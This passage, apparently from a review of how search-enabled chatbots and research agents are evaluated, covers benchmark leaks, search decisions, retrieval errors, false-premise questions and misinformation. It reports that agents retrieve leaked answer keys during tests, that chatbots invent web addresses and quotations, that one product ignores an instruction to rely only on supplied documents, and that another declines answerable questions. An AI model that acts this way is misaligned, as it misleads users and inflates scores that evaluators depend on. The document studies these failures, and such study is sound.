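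Wang and colleagues studied six medical tests and distinguished three kinds of leak. A search may return a web address that belongs to a known test, a page with the question but no answer, or a page with both. Only the third kind reliably helped. On MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, they recorded 769 steps at which the Tongyi Deep Research system retrieved the answer. Its current answer was correct 19% of the time before such a step and 79% afterwards. The difference is somewhat exaggerated because they counted the system as wrong when it had not yet settled on an answer.

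Finding the answer key does not always raise the score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both question and answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams. But it scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks could have added little. *TaxoBench* (2026) tests whether research agents can find and organise the papers covered by an expert survey. In the 504 runs it audited, agents retrieved the survey they were supposed to reconstruct 119 times, and most of these cases involved the weakest agents.

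The most recent audit covers BrowseComp. Pang and colleagues searched the logs of five agents for web addresses and queries connected with the test, then had a language model check whether the retrieved text matched the question. They compared accuracy before and after blocking the leaks.

| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those runs, before → after | Overall accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
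| Agents-A1 | 11.2 | 91.6 → 46.5 | 63.4 → 58.3 |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3 | 89.1 → 62.2 | 68.6 → 65.9 |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8 | 86.9 → 75.4 | 70.2 → 69.6 |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3 | 81.0 → 76.2 | 64.2 → 64.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1 | 77.8 → 51.9 | 71.3 → 70.8 |

Agents-A1 still answered almost half of the affected questions correctly after the block. Marking every leaked answer wrong would have lowered its score by about 10 points instead of 5, so rerunning the questions gives a fairer correction. The block also moved Agents-A1 from ahead of Glasseeker-9B to behind it. Glasseeker-9B scored 61.6% with the block in place. Pang and colleagues built Glasseeker, so they had an interest in that result, but they released the code, which makes the block easy for others to repeat.

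Their block covers dataset pages on Hugging Face, GitHub repositories, and addresses and queries that contain a test's name. It would miss a blog post that copies a question without naming the test. It could also hide legitimate evidence, such as a GitHub page about the software vulnerability in a question. Live benchmarks need this protection too, even though their new questions have had little time to spread. LiveBrowseComp's questions are already on Hugging Face, where a system could find them.

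### Scores of late-2026 models

Current models score far higher on BrowseComp than those in the 2025 and early 2026 studies. OpenAI reports 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 91.2% for Kimi K3, a Chinese model with public weights. Differences of a point or two mean little because scores from different testing software are not strictly comparable, as *Jais 3* (2026) warns about its own BrowseComp comparison.

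OpenAI's table has no closed-book scores beside these figures, so it does not show how much search contributed. BrowseComp had been public for about a year when GPT-6 Astra's training data ended. If Astra could answer 28% of the questions closed-book, as GPT-5.5 could, then search found the answers to at least 88% of the rest. If Astra could answer 70% closed-book, that minimum falls to 72%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 48.1% on LiveBrowseComp, the highest of the models that Pang and colleagues ran themselves in October. Anyone who runs Astra on LiveBrowseComp would have to repeat the closed-book test first, because many of the facts now predate Astra's cutoff.

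## When models fail to search or find the wrong page

A system with search can get a news question wrong because it answers from memory instead of searching. It can also search but rely on a page that is old, irrelevant or about something slightly different. Both faults lower an accuracy score in the same way, but developers have to fix them in different parts of the system.

### Deciding when to search

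US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Shortly before 9 a.m. Eastern time that day, Wired asked ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. Wired used the free, default versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini because most people use those, according to Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Perplexity said such claims "likely originate from misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". The AI critic Marcus notes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Gemini did not make this mistake.

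Wired called the denials "expected behavior" for models whose training data end on a fixed date, which was September 2024 for that version of ChatGPT. The Tow Center disagreed in Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, this time it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers concluded that the problem was how ChatGPT determines when to search.

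Chatbots don't search before every reply, because searching takes time and costs money. Routing software uses a question's wording and context to determine whether a search is worthwhile, and companies don't disclose how. Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so had spent less computing power on it. The Tow Center's researchers argue that users can't see or control these signals. They consider it a product defect if a company advertises live search and its chatbot doesn't use it for a plain question about current events.

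The retest is weak evidence for their explanation. It used only one question, and far more articles about the raid existed by 5 January, so ChatGPT may have searched on both days and found only old pages on 3 January. The better replies from Claude and Gemini make this less likely, since they suggest that useful pages were already online that morning. Perplexity described Maduro as president "as of late 2025", so it may have relied on old pages instead of skipping the search. A search log would show whether each chatbot searched and what it found, but neither company published one.

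### Scoring the decision

In *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) measured how often models search when they should. Half of their 400 questions are about news articles from 17 and 18 November 2025, dates they believe fall after the training cutoffs of all the models they tested. The other half are general-knowledge questions, such as which treaty regulates the trade in conventional arms. Each question has four possible answers and a fifth option, "Not enough information to answer". Ideally, a model would search for the news questions and answer the rest from memory.

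The Net Awareness Score (NAS) covers the news questions, and the Knowledge Integrity Score (KIS) covers the general-knowledge questions. Each is the average of the points below, so it ranges from −1 to 1. A judge model checks whether a reason is sound by comparing it with a reference explanation.

| What the model did | NAS points | KIS points |
|---|---|---|
| Searched and answered correctly | 1 | −1 |
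| Searched, then answered wrongly or abstained | 0 | −1 |
| Answered correctly without searching, for a sound reason | 0 | 1 |
| Answered correctly without searching, for an unsound reason | −1 | 0 |
| Answered wrongly without searching | −1 | 0 |
| Abstained without searching | −1 | −1 |

Pathirage and Srijomkwan published their results in October 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025. The search rates in the table are percentages. A time cue is a word or date such as "recent", "today" or "2025".

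| Model | Searched, general questions | Searched, news questions | News with a time cue | News without one | NAS | KIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 1 | 92 | 98 | 82 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 1 | 90 | 99 | 77 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 | 64 | 62 | 66 | −0.15 | 0.42 |
| Mistral Small | 0 | 20 | 34 | 2 | −0.51 | 0.80 |

Mistral Small searched for only 39 of the 191 news questions with usable results, but answered 38 of those correctly. Without searching, it abstained on 90 questions, answered 42 correctly and got 20 wrong. If the judge model had accepted its reasons for all 42 correct answers, its NAS would have been (38 − 90 − 20) / 191, or −0.38. The published score of −0.51 implies that the judge rejected its reasons for about 25 of those answers.

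Most of this penalty is for abstaining. NAS penalises "not enough information" as heavily as a fabrication, on the principle that a system with a search tool should use it when it lacks an answer. That makes sense for a developer, but a user is much better off with an abstention than a fabrication. If abstentions without a search earned 0 points, Mistral Small would rise from −0.38 to 0.09. Pathirage and Srijomkwan propose that future scores should measure recognising a gap in knowledge separately from acting on it.

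Time cues appear in 58% of the news questions but in only one of the 200 general-knowledge questions, so a model could score well by reacting to the wording. Without a cue, GPT-5 mini's NAS fell from 0.83 to 0.58 and Grok 4 Fast's fell from 0.85 to 0.57. Wired's question about Maduro, as Slashdot reports it, had no date and no word like "recent", which may help explain why ChatGPT didn't search. Missing cues may not fully explain the lower scores, though, because the questions with and without cues are about different facts, and some may look more familiar to a model. A cleaner experiment would ask each question with and without the date.

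Pathirage and Srijomkwan report faults in their measurements. Their software recorded a search for every reply from a fifth model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, whether or not it had searched, so they excluded Gemini from the comparison. They had meant to tell every model to search only for current information or obscure facts, but GPT-5 mini never received this instruction, so comparing it with Mistral Small is unfair. The contrast between Grok 4 Fast and Mistral is more convincing because Grok did receive the instruction, along with a stray sentence about invoices, and still searched for 90% of the news questions.

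The results for Claude 3.5 Haiku are hard to interpret because the search results may never have reached the step that produced its final answer. It abstained after 79 of its 124 apparent searches, and in 31 of those cases it mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date in its reason. The judge model is another weakness, because nobody compared its decisions with human decisions. Ignoring its verdicts raises the KIS of GPT-5 mini, Grok 4 Fast and Mistral Small to between 0.97 and 0.99.

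Some of the questions are faulty too. One reference answer relies on a statement that a television series returned on "Sunday, November 18, 2025", but that date was a Tuesday. Other questions mention "the article" without naming it. These faults probably explain some of the 12% of news questions on which GPT-5 mini and Grok abstained even after searching.

### Finding the right page

Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test by the Tow Center of whether search tools could trace a quotation to its source. The researchers took excerpts from ten articles by each of 20 publishers, using only excerpts whose source appeared in the first three results of a Google search. They gave the excerpts to eight tools, including ChatGPT Search, Perplexity, Copilot and Gemini, and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address.

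When the tools couldn't find an article, they seldom declined to answer and often guessed. Several invented web addresses or cited copies of the article on other sites. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Some of the publishers block AI companies' software from their websites, so a tool may have been unable to access a page that Google could find. Even then, it could have said that it had no answer.

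Eleven months later, chatbots did well on a different task. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them on BBC News stories every day from 9 to 22 February 2026. The researchers collected each day's top 15 articles from each of six BBC services: English (for the US and Canada), French (for Africa), Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. The services have their own journalists and do not simply translate the English stories.

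Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions a day in each language, each with five options. Each question was about a detail, such as a figure, a place or a quotation, and the wrong options included numbers close to the correct one and facts about the wrong person. All six chatbots answered the same questions at the same time, each using its own company's search, usually within 24 hours of publication. The test produced 2,100 questions and 12,600 answers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

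| Chatbot | All languages | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6 | 96.6 | 90.0 |
| Grok 4 | 95.0 | 96.9 | 86.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7 | 96.0 | 88.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.4 | 95.7 | 82.0 |
| GPT-5 | 85.0 | 88.6 | 75.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0 | 74.3 | 54.6 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since then. Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Grok 4 means little, because Gemini generated the questions and may have worded them in ways that suited it. These questions were well formed, and accuracy fell much further when the researchers inserted false premises. The choice of publisher probably also raised the scores, since search engines index the BBC thoroughly, and questions about stories in a small local newspaper would be harder.

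A chatbot could answer correctly without finding the original article. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never cited the BBC, while Grok 4 cited it in 28.5% of its replies. The BBC forbids many AI companies from copying its pages, so the difference may reflect each company's compliance as much as the quality of its search. Chatbots that cited sources more often were not always more accurate either. Gemini 3 Pro was more accurate than GPT-5, though it cited a source in 84.7% of its replies and GPT-5 did so in 97.8%.

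### Removing the answer options, or the search

People who ask a chatbot about the news don't supply five possible answers. On 6 April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues gave the chatbots one day's questions with and without the options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with the options to between 70.2% and 71.1% without them, depending on which of three judge models graded the replies. Individual chatbots lost between 11 percentage points (Gemini 3 Pro) and 22 (GPT-4o mini), but their ranking did not change.

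Lucky guesses explain only a small part of this fall. If the chatbots had picked at random whenever they didn't know the answer, a score of 86.9% would mean that they knew about 83.6% of the answers. The options must have helped in other ways too. They let a chatbot rule out implausible answers, and they can reveal that it has found the wrong page. When GPT-5 was asked in Arabic how many residents the authorities had evacuated from the flooded Moroccan city of Ksar el-Kebir, it found two pages that gave 50,000. The only sign that something was wrong was that 50,000 was not among the options. GPT-5 then chose 10,000 instead of the BBC's figure of about 180,000, which was also an option.

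With search turned off, the chatbots still answered 51–61% of the English questions correctly, compared with 20% for random guesses. Turning search on raised accuracy by 31 percentage points for GPT-5 and 46 for Grok 4. Grok averaged 12.2 errors on each day's 25 questions without search and 0.8 with it, so search corrected at least 93% of its errors. For GPT-5, search corrected at least about 73%.

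### Why accuracy was lower in Hindi

Every chatbot did worst in Hindi. Average accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 88.9–91.3% in the other five languages. Without search, GPT-5 answered about 60% of the Hindi questions correctly, slightly more than in English. But search added only 15 points in Hindi, so it may have helped GPT-5 answer as few as 38% of the questions it had missed. This suggests that GPT-5 understood the Hindi questions well enough but its search failed to find the right pages.

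Suzgun and colleagues suspect that the search systems retrieve English sources, which report different details. For Hindi questions, the chatbots cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet. But this can't be the whole explanation, because English Wikipedia was also among the three most-cited sites for Arabic, Russian and Turkish, where accuracy was close to that in English. Even for Hindi, English Wikipedia made up only 3.1% of citations.

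Other causes may be more specific to Hindi. Search engines may index less text in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, or fail to match different spellings of Indian names. BBC Hindi also publishes more stories about local events, transport and education, subjects on which the chatbots did worse in every language. When the researchers compared only education questions, the gap shrank but did not disappear. They sent every request from servers in the United States, which may have led search engines to favour English pages. Repeating the Hindi questions from a server in India would be a simple way to test this.

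### What kinds of errors the chatbots made

Suzgun and colleagues had three judge models sort the 1,497 wrong answers into eight categories. All three judges agreed on 54.5% of the errors. Each judge chose a different category for 9.4% of them, and a fixed order of priority determined which category was used, so the category figures are approximate.

| Category | Share of errors (%) | What went wrong |
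|---|---|---|
| Retrieval failure | 38.8 | The search found nothing relevant, or not enough |
| Source divergence | 32.7 | The chatbot used a relevant source with different details |
| Answer formatting | 9.2 | The chatbot had the right information but gave a malformed answer |
| Inference override | 8.2 | The chatbot replaced what it had found with its own reasoning |
| Entity misbinding | 4.5 | The chatbot attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place |
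| Reading comprehension | 3.3 | The chatbot misread the right source |
| Temporal misalignment | 1.8 | The chatbot confused dates or gave outdated information |
| Qualifier binding | 1.5 | The chatbot dropped an important word such as "proposed" |

Sources can give different answers to the same question. When asked in Hindi what percentage of the world's working merchant mariners are Indian, GPT-5 answered 10% and cited a maritime news site, while the BBC Hindi article gave 7%. English-language shipping publications commonly give 10–12%, so GPT-5 had accurately reported a published figure.

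The two largest categories make up 71.5% of the errors, so Suzgun and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is retrieval, not reasoning, though they acknowledge that the distinction is less clear than the percentages make it appear. The model writes the search query and chooses which results to trust, so a "retrieval" error may begin with a poor decision by the model.

The breakdown is also weighted toward OpenAI's two models, which made nearly two-thirds of the errors. GPT-4o mini, the weakest of the six chatbots, made about 650, and GPT-5 made about 315. Inference overrides accounted for 21.2% of Gemini 3 Pro's errors, compared with less than 10% for each of the others.

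### Should a different good source count as an error?

Suzgun and colleagues call replies like the one about Indian sailors "smart wrong" answers. They gave credit for a correct detail from any source, but they used the BBC's version to decide which detail was correct. Whether that is fair depends on how the other source's version differs from the BBC's.

Sometimes the other source answers a different question. If someone asks about a country's total imports and the chatbot gives the figure for crude oil, the answer is wrong however accurately it repeats the page. An early evacuation figure is also wrong when a later, higher one is available. A question can also specify its source. One question in the test asked about the contents of a particular BBC article, so only the article's version was correct.

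The question about Indian sailors is harder to defend. It did not mention the BBC, the year of the data or who counts as a working mariner, and estimates differ. The most useful reply would give both figures and their sources, but a multiple-choice test can't reward it. Another question was how many people had watched Bad Bunny's Super Bowl half-time show "according to the report", but it didn't specify which report. The BBC gave 125 million. Gemini 3 Pro found figures of about 125 million for the game, 128.2 million for the half-time show and 135 million in some headlines. It chose 135 million, partly because that matched one of the options. The 128.2 million figure, based on Nielsen ratings, may have been the best answer, but it wasn't an option.

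Even if every source-divergence error counted as correct, the average score would rise only from 88.1% to 92.0%. Hindi would gain more than French, the language with the next-lowest score, but would still score lower, at about 87% compared with 93%. The disputed cases therefore can't fully explain the lower accuracy in Hindi, although the study's few faulty reference answers add some uncertainty. Question writers can avoid many of these disputes by searching for competing figures before they accept a question, or by stating the source and date in the question.

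### When search results conflict or don't help

A good search could usually find a page that clearly answered the BBC questions. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests models on questions with unhelpful search results. Six researchers spent eight months writing the 254 questions in its Seal-Hard set, which sound natural but for which Google returns conflicting answers or no correct answer. Some require counting items or telling similar events apart. The researchers plan to update the answers when facts change. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Seal-Hard.

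| Model | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 37.8 | 63.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.9 | 60.2 |
| o3 | not tested | 32.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 20.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 13.8 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4 | 11.0 |

Search halved the score of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from China. Its accuracy fell from 32.9% to 15.2% on questions whose answers never change, but rose from zero to 5.4% on questions about 2025. The search results apparently led it to drop many correct answers and supplied few new ones.

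How a system searches also affects its score. The OpenAI models in the table used ChatGPT's built-in search, but DeepSeek-R1 could not run its own searches, so the researchers pasted Google results into its input. When they did the same with GPT-4.1, it scored 14.6%, slightly below its score without search. The table therefore doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1 would do badly with a search tool it could control.

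Pham and colleagues also kept a harder set, Seal-0, of 111 questions that several models, including GPT-4.1, had failed in all of 10 to 15 attempts. GPT-5 with search answered 43.2% of them, but the researchers tested it after publishing the questions, so it may have found some of the answers online. They report that giving models more time to reason did not reliably help and suggest that longer reasoning may amplify misleading evidence. o3's results only weakly support that explanation. It scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% at low, medium and high effort, or 13, 19 and 16 correct answers, and differences that small could be due to chance.

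Seal-Hard questions are hard for people too. Five researchers who had not helped write the test tried 50 of them, with Google and up to 15 minutes for each. They averaged 38.8% and the best scored 64%, compared with 28% for o3. Their average rose only to 50.4% when they were given five pages per question, one with the right answer and four with misleading or conflicting information.

Models also struggled when they were given the right pages. With only the supporting pages in their input, GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek-R1 49.2%. This limits what one can conclude from the BBC study, in which chatbots rarely misread the right source, because finding one detail in a news article is much easier than comparing several events or counting entries in a table.

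Adding irrelevant pages lowered accuracy further, especially for weaker models. With the useful page placed ahead of 12 unhelpful ones, GPT-4o mini answered 24.0% of the questions correctly. With 30 unhelpful pages, it answered only 3.9% correctly. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell much less, from 32.7% to 29.5%.

*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) gives more recent evidence about misleading pages. It reports on an August test that NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, built from false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. The chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than the chatbots, so people who read those summaries may get less reliable answers than chatbot tests suggest.

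### The same model with different search systems

On LiveNewsBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 82% to 40% when it used its developer's own search service instead of the software that Zhang and colleagues wrote. GPT-5.2's score rose from 74% to 90% when it switched to its own developer's service. Claude's 42-point drop is larger than the gap between most of the models tested.

The researchers' software used Tavily, a commercial search engine, returned ten results per query and limited the number of queries and page visits. Zhang and colleagues did not control how many searches the companies' own services ran. They suggest that the services may also differ in their instructions to the model, their search engine and the model's familiarity with the tools.

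Anthropic's search is probably not simply poor, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 also used it in the BBC study and answered 95.7% of the English questions correctly. Those questions had answer options and needed only one article, whereas LiveNewsBench's questions have no options and draw on several articles. But Suzgun and colleagues measured a fall of at most about 22 points when they removed the options, and a fall that large would still leave Claude above 70%. A setting in the LiveNewsBench run, or a change by Anthropic between the two tests, could explain part of the difference. Gemini 3 Pro shows a similar contrast, scoring 60.5% on LiveNewsBench with the researchers' software and 93.7% on the BBC questions with Google's search.

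A model can also score badly because it formats its search or page requests incorrectly. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 48% on LiveNewsBench, but it used the wrong format for these requests in 44% of the samples, compared with 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking. Limits on searching can cause similar failures. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning scored 20% when limited to one query and 79% when allowed three. Some of that gain came from the extra searches, but Zhang and colleagues found that models with public weights often broke the rules when the limit was low, and the software then counted the question as failed.

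## Questions with false premises or no available answer

A model that makes up an answer to an ordinary news question is occasionally right, but this can't happen when the question assumes something untrue. If someone asks how many people a fire injured and there was no fire, any number the model gives is wrong, and a tester can tell without a search log that the model had no good basis for it.

### Four kinds of question

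These questions come in several types, and each calls for a different reply. The examples below again use the fictional town of Alder Creek, whose council voted 5–2 in November 2026 to buy the old Harlow cannery and turn it into a library.

| Kind | Question | What is wrong | Good reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real event, one altered detail | Why did the council vote to turn the cannery into a police station? | The plan is for a library | Corrects the purpose |
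| Invented event | How many people did the cannery fire on 20 November injure? | There was no fire | Says it found no report of a fire |
| Circulating false claim | Why did the town buy the cannery from the mayor's brother? | Social media posts name him as the seller, but the deed names someone else | Says the claim is false and cites the deed |
| Answer missing from the sources supplied | Which two councillors voted against the purchase? | The only document supplied gives the vote count without names | Says the document doesn't name them |

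Search helps with some of these more than others. A good search for the altered detail finds a page with the correct one. A search for the invented fire finds nothing, but a small real fire might also go unreported for a day, so "I found no report of a fire" is a safer answer than "There was no fire". A search for the circulating claim may return pages that repeat it.

The question about the councillors has a true answer, so a model can still get it right by luck. A model that can list all seven members and picks two at random has a 1 in 21 chance of being right.

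### Altering one detail in a real story

Suzgun and colleagues included a false-premise test in their study of chatbots and BBC News. They used Gemini 3 Flash to write 100 questions from four days of US and Canadian stories. Each question contained one subtle falsehood, such as the wrong person, a wrong date or an invented detail. The questions kept the main test's five answer options and added a sixth, "Insufficient information to answer". The researchers tested four chatbots, leaving out Gemini 3 Flash because it had written the questions and GPT-4o mini because its scores were already low.

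One question asked what percentage of Project 2025, a conservative plan for the US government, the White House had started or completed, according to the Heritage Foundation, the think tank that published the plan. The BBC article gave a figure of 53% but attributed it to the Center for Progressive Reform. Since 53% was one of the options, a chatbot that matched the number and overlooked the name would choose it. Because the figure is real, the test measures how readily a chatbot accepts a user's false premise as well as how readily it makes things up.

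Another question asked who was in the group of six that survived an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The tempting option, six friends and three mountain guides, described the nine people who died. A careful reader could have rejected all five specific options without searching, because each lists nine people.

The four chatbots scored 88–96% on the ordinary questions from the same four days and 19–70% on the altered questions. The researchers also checked how often each chatbot flagged the false premise, by pointing it out or correcting it in its reasoning. Because there were 100 questions, the difference in percentage points between a chatbot's score and its flagging rate is the minimum number of questions on which the two results disagreed.

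| Chatbot | Correct option (%) | Flagged the premise (%) | What the figures imply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70 | 59 | At least 11 correct answers without a flag |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55 | 80 | At least 25 flags followed by a wrong answer |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46 | 78 | At least 32 flags followed by a wrong answer |
| GPT-5 | 19 | 36 | At least 17 flags followed by a wrong answer |

### Noticing the falsehood and choosing the right option

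Suzgun and colleagues conclude that detecting a false premise and finding the right answer are partly separate abilities. In their view, Grok's search often found the correct information even when Grok didn't detect the false premise. Claude detected false premises more often but then failed to find the right alternative, or chose a wrong option anyway.

The scoring complicates this explanation. As the paper describes the test, a model gets credit for rejecting the premise or recovering the true facts, but in the abstract, accuracy means abstaining. In both of the examples above, "Insufficient information to answer" is the only option that avoids the falsehood. Suppose Claude explained that the 53% came from the Center for Progressive Reform and then chose 53%. It would get credit for detection but not for accuracy, although the user would have learned the figure and its source. In a free-text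 test, that might be the best possible reply.

Grok could have chosen "Insufficient information" only because it found no figure from the Heritage Foundation. That is a reasonable way to reach the right option, but the user wouldn't learn that the question contained a mistake. The researchers argue that flagging the mistake matters in its own right, because it warns the user even if the chatbot then answers wrongly.

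A more serious weakness is that the ordinary questions didn't include the sixth option, "Insufficient information". A chatbot that always chose it could get full marks on the altered questions while being useless for news. Grok may lead partly because it chooses that option more readily. The drop from 88–96% to 19–70% also combines the effects of two changes, the false premise and the new option. Running the original questions with the same six options would separate them.

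GPT-5 probably wasn't choosing at random, even though its 19% is close to the 16.7% expected by chance, since at least some questions had a wrong option that closely matched the article. Suzgun and colleagues suggest that models accept the user's claims and then look for pages that fit them. The models' search queries would be the best evidence for this. A model that had accepted the premise would search for the Heritage Foundation's figure, while one checking the premise would search for the source of the 53%.

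The researchers describe the results as suggestive, not as a measure of everyday errors. They used one method of altering questions, in one language, over four days. People who misremember a story may make mistakes that are easier to spot than the ones in the altered questions. With 100 questions, the margin of error on each score is up to about 10 percentage points, so the difference between Gemini 3 Pro and Claude could be chance. The gap between Grok and GPT-5 is far too large to be chance, and GPT-5 did badly on all four days, scoring between 12% and 28%. Newer models have since replaced all four.

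### Questions the documents can't answer

Many companies sell systems that answer questions from a customer's own documents, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the documents don't contain the answer, the system is supposed to say so. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) tested this in *Why RAGs Hallucinate* with "knowledge-gap canaries", questions whose answers are absent from the documents.

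They collected one web page for each of 1,000 short general-knowledge questions, then found that 18 of the pages didn't contain the answer. They hadn't planned these gaps, but they kept the 18 questions as canaries. In August 2026, they loaded the 1,000 pages into three commercial products and asked every question three times, which gave each product 54 chances to answer a canary.

| Product | Model | Canaries answered, out of 54 | Correct | Wrong |
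|---|---|---|---|---|
| CustomGPT.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 9 (16.7%) | 6 | 3 |
| OpenAI's file search | GPT-5.4 | 12 (22.2%) | 6 | 6 |
| Google's File Search | Gemini 3 Flash | 53 (98.1%) | 33 | 20 |

The percentages show how often each product answered without support from the documents, not how often it fabricated an answer. Gemini probably drew most of its 33 correct answers from its training. The share of trials with wrong answers is a closer estimate of fabrication, although some of those answers may come from confusing similar facts. That share was 37% for Gemini (20 answers), 11% for OpenAI's product and 6% for CustomGPT.ai's.

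Gemini's correct answers still broke the rules of the test, because Do Rosario and colleagues had instructed the Google and OpenAI products to rely on the documents and had given them a phrase for declining. CustomGPT.ai's platform doesn't accept an instruction with each request, so its product never received this one, yet it declined the most questions.

CustomGPT.ai's product was sometimes too cautious. Across the three rounds, it declined 289 times on questions whose answers were in the documents, or about 10% of the time. In 258 of those cases, its search had returned no sources. Judging from the published totals, OpenAI's product declined about 2% of the answerable questions. Yet it did almost as well on the canaries, answering four of the 18 while CustomGPT.ai's answered three, a difference too small to be meaningful.

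CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, but they disclose this and have released their logs. A bigger limitation is that they used only 18 questions, and asking each one three times doesn't add variety. The difference between Gemini and the other two products is large enough to be credible despite the small number of questions.

The researchers expect that a product that never declines to answer will fabricate more on private documents, where its training can't supply the answer, but they didn't test this. Recent news would be convenient for such a test. A tester could load a week of articles, leave out the one that answers a question, and check that no other article contains the answer. A model whose training ended months earlier couldn't remember the answer, so almost any specific reply would be a guess or a fabrication. LiveBrowseComp reports a similar experiment with deleted documents,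 but the questions in that experiment were old enough for models to know some of the answers.

### Claims that are already circulating

A chatbot may find many pages that support a false claim if governments or social media users spread it. In the test that Huo describes, NPR and NewsGuard chose 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran that first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026. They wrote two questions about each, a neutral one ("Did this happen?") and a leading one ("Why did this happen?"). In mid-July, NewsGuard's researchers asked six chatbots with web access all 30 questions: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

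NPR then asked three things about each reply: whether it opened with an accurate answer or challenged the premise, whether it analysed the claim or its sources accurately at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. A reply that met all three criteria counted as a debunk, one that met none was a complete failure, and anything in between was "muddled". On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

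When asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled in June, all six chatbots corrected the premise. Meta AI did worse when asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment. It attributed the claim to the French magazine *Le Point*, but the magazine had never published it, and the claim came from a video imitating the magazine. Meta AI didn't add until the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation, and NPR didn't count this as a debunk. Google objected that many of the "failed" replies contained useful context and links, and that few people ask such questions.

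A year earlier, NewsGuard (2025) had reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 35% of the time, up from 18% in 2024. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase to companies making chatbots decline fewer questions and giving them access to the web. Both changes improved some answers but also gave the chatbots more opportunities to repeat falsehoods. The 2026 result looks better, but it is unclear how much the chatbots improved because the tests used different questions and chatbots.

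### Why Full Fact found so many errors

The models look much worse in Full Fact's trial, published two days before NPR's. About seven of the 39 major errors it found involved written claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a false story that the commentator Katie Hopkins had confronted Muslim MPs in the House of Commons. Grok treated an unrelated notice about a Manchester council lease as evidence that officials had started preparing a northern office for Andy Burnham before he was elected to Parliament.

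The two results don't necessarily conflict, since Full Fact's count of errors gives no error rate. Also, NPR and NewsGuard tested the chatbots that most Americans use, while Full Fact used developer access.

Timing probably matters too, because there may have been no correction online when Full Fact first asked each question. NPR and NewsGuard chose stories that had already spread widely, some for months, which gave fact-checkers more time to respond. Huo cites a working paper by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich that found AI tools make more errors when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. In the NPR test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed replies than in its successful ones.

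Grading can widen the gap further. When Full Fact asked whether Prince William had challenged London's mayor over the city's priorities, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly replied that there were no such reports. It then falsely added that King Charles had intervened in London's affairs, and linked to fake news articles as evidence. Full Fact counted this as a major error. NPR checked only the main claim and the central facts, so it would probably have counted the reply as a debunk.

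Full Fact's later *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* shows how much the choice of questions matters. Full Fact staff put the same 22 questions to leading models every day for ten weeks, on subjects including voter identification and support for asylum seekers. No model repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. The models' errors included giving outdated figures and presenting rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Reliable pages on these long-running subjects are much easier to find than a correction to a rumour from that morning.

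### Rejecting something true

A model can also reject a true premise. When Full Fact asked whether Britain's prime minister had banned New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, from the UK, Grok correctly said no but attributed a made-up quotation to Mamdani. When Full Fact asked again after publishing its fact check, Grok dropped the quotation but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor of New York. Grok also wrongly denied that the political party Reform UK had said it would keep free prescriptions in Wales. ChatGPT made the same kind of error when it denied that US forces had captured Nicolás Maduro.

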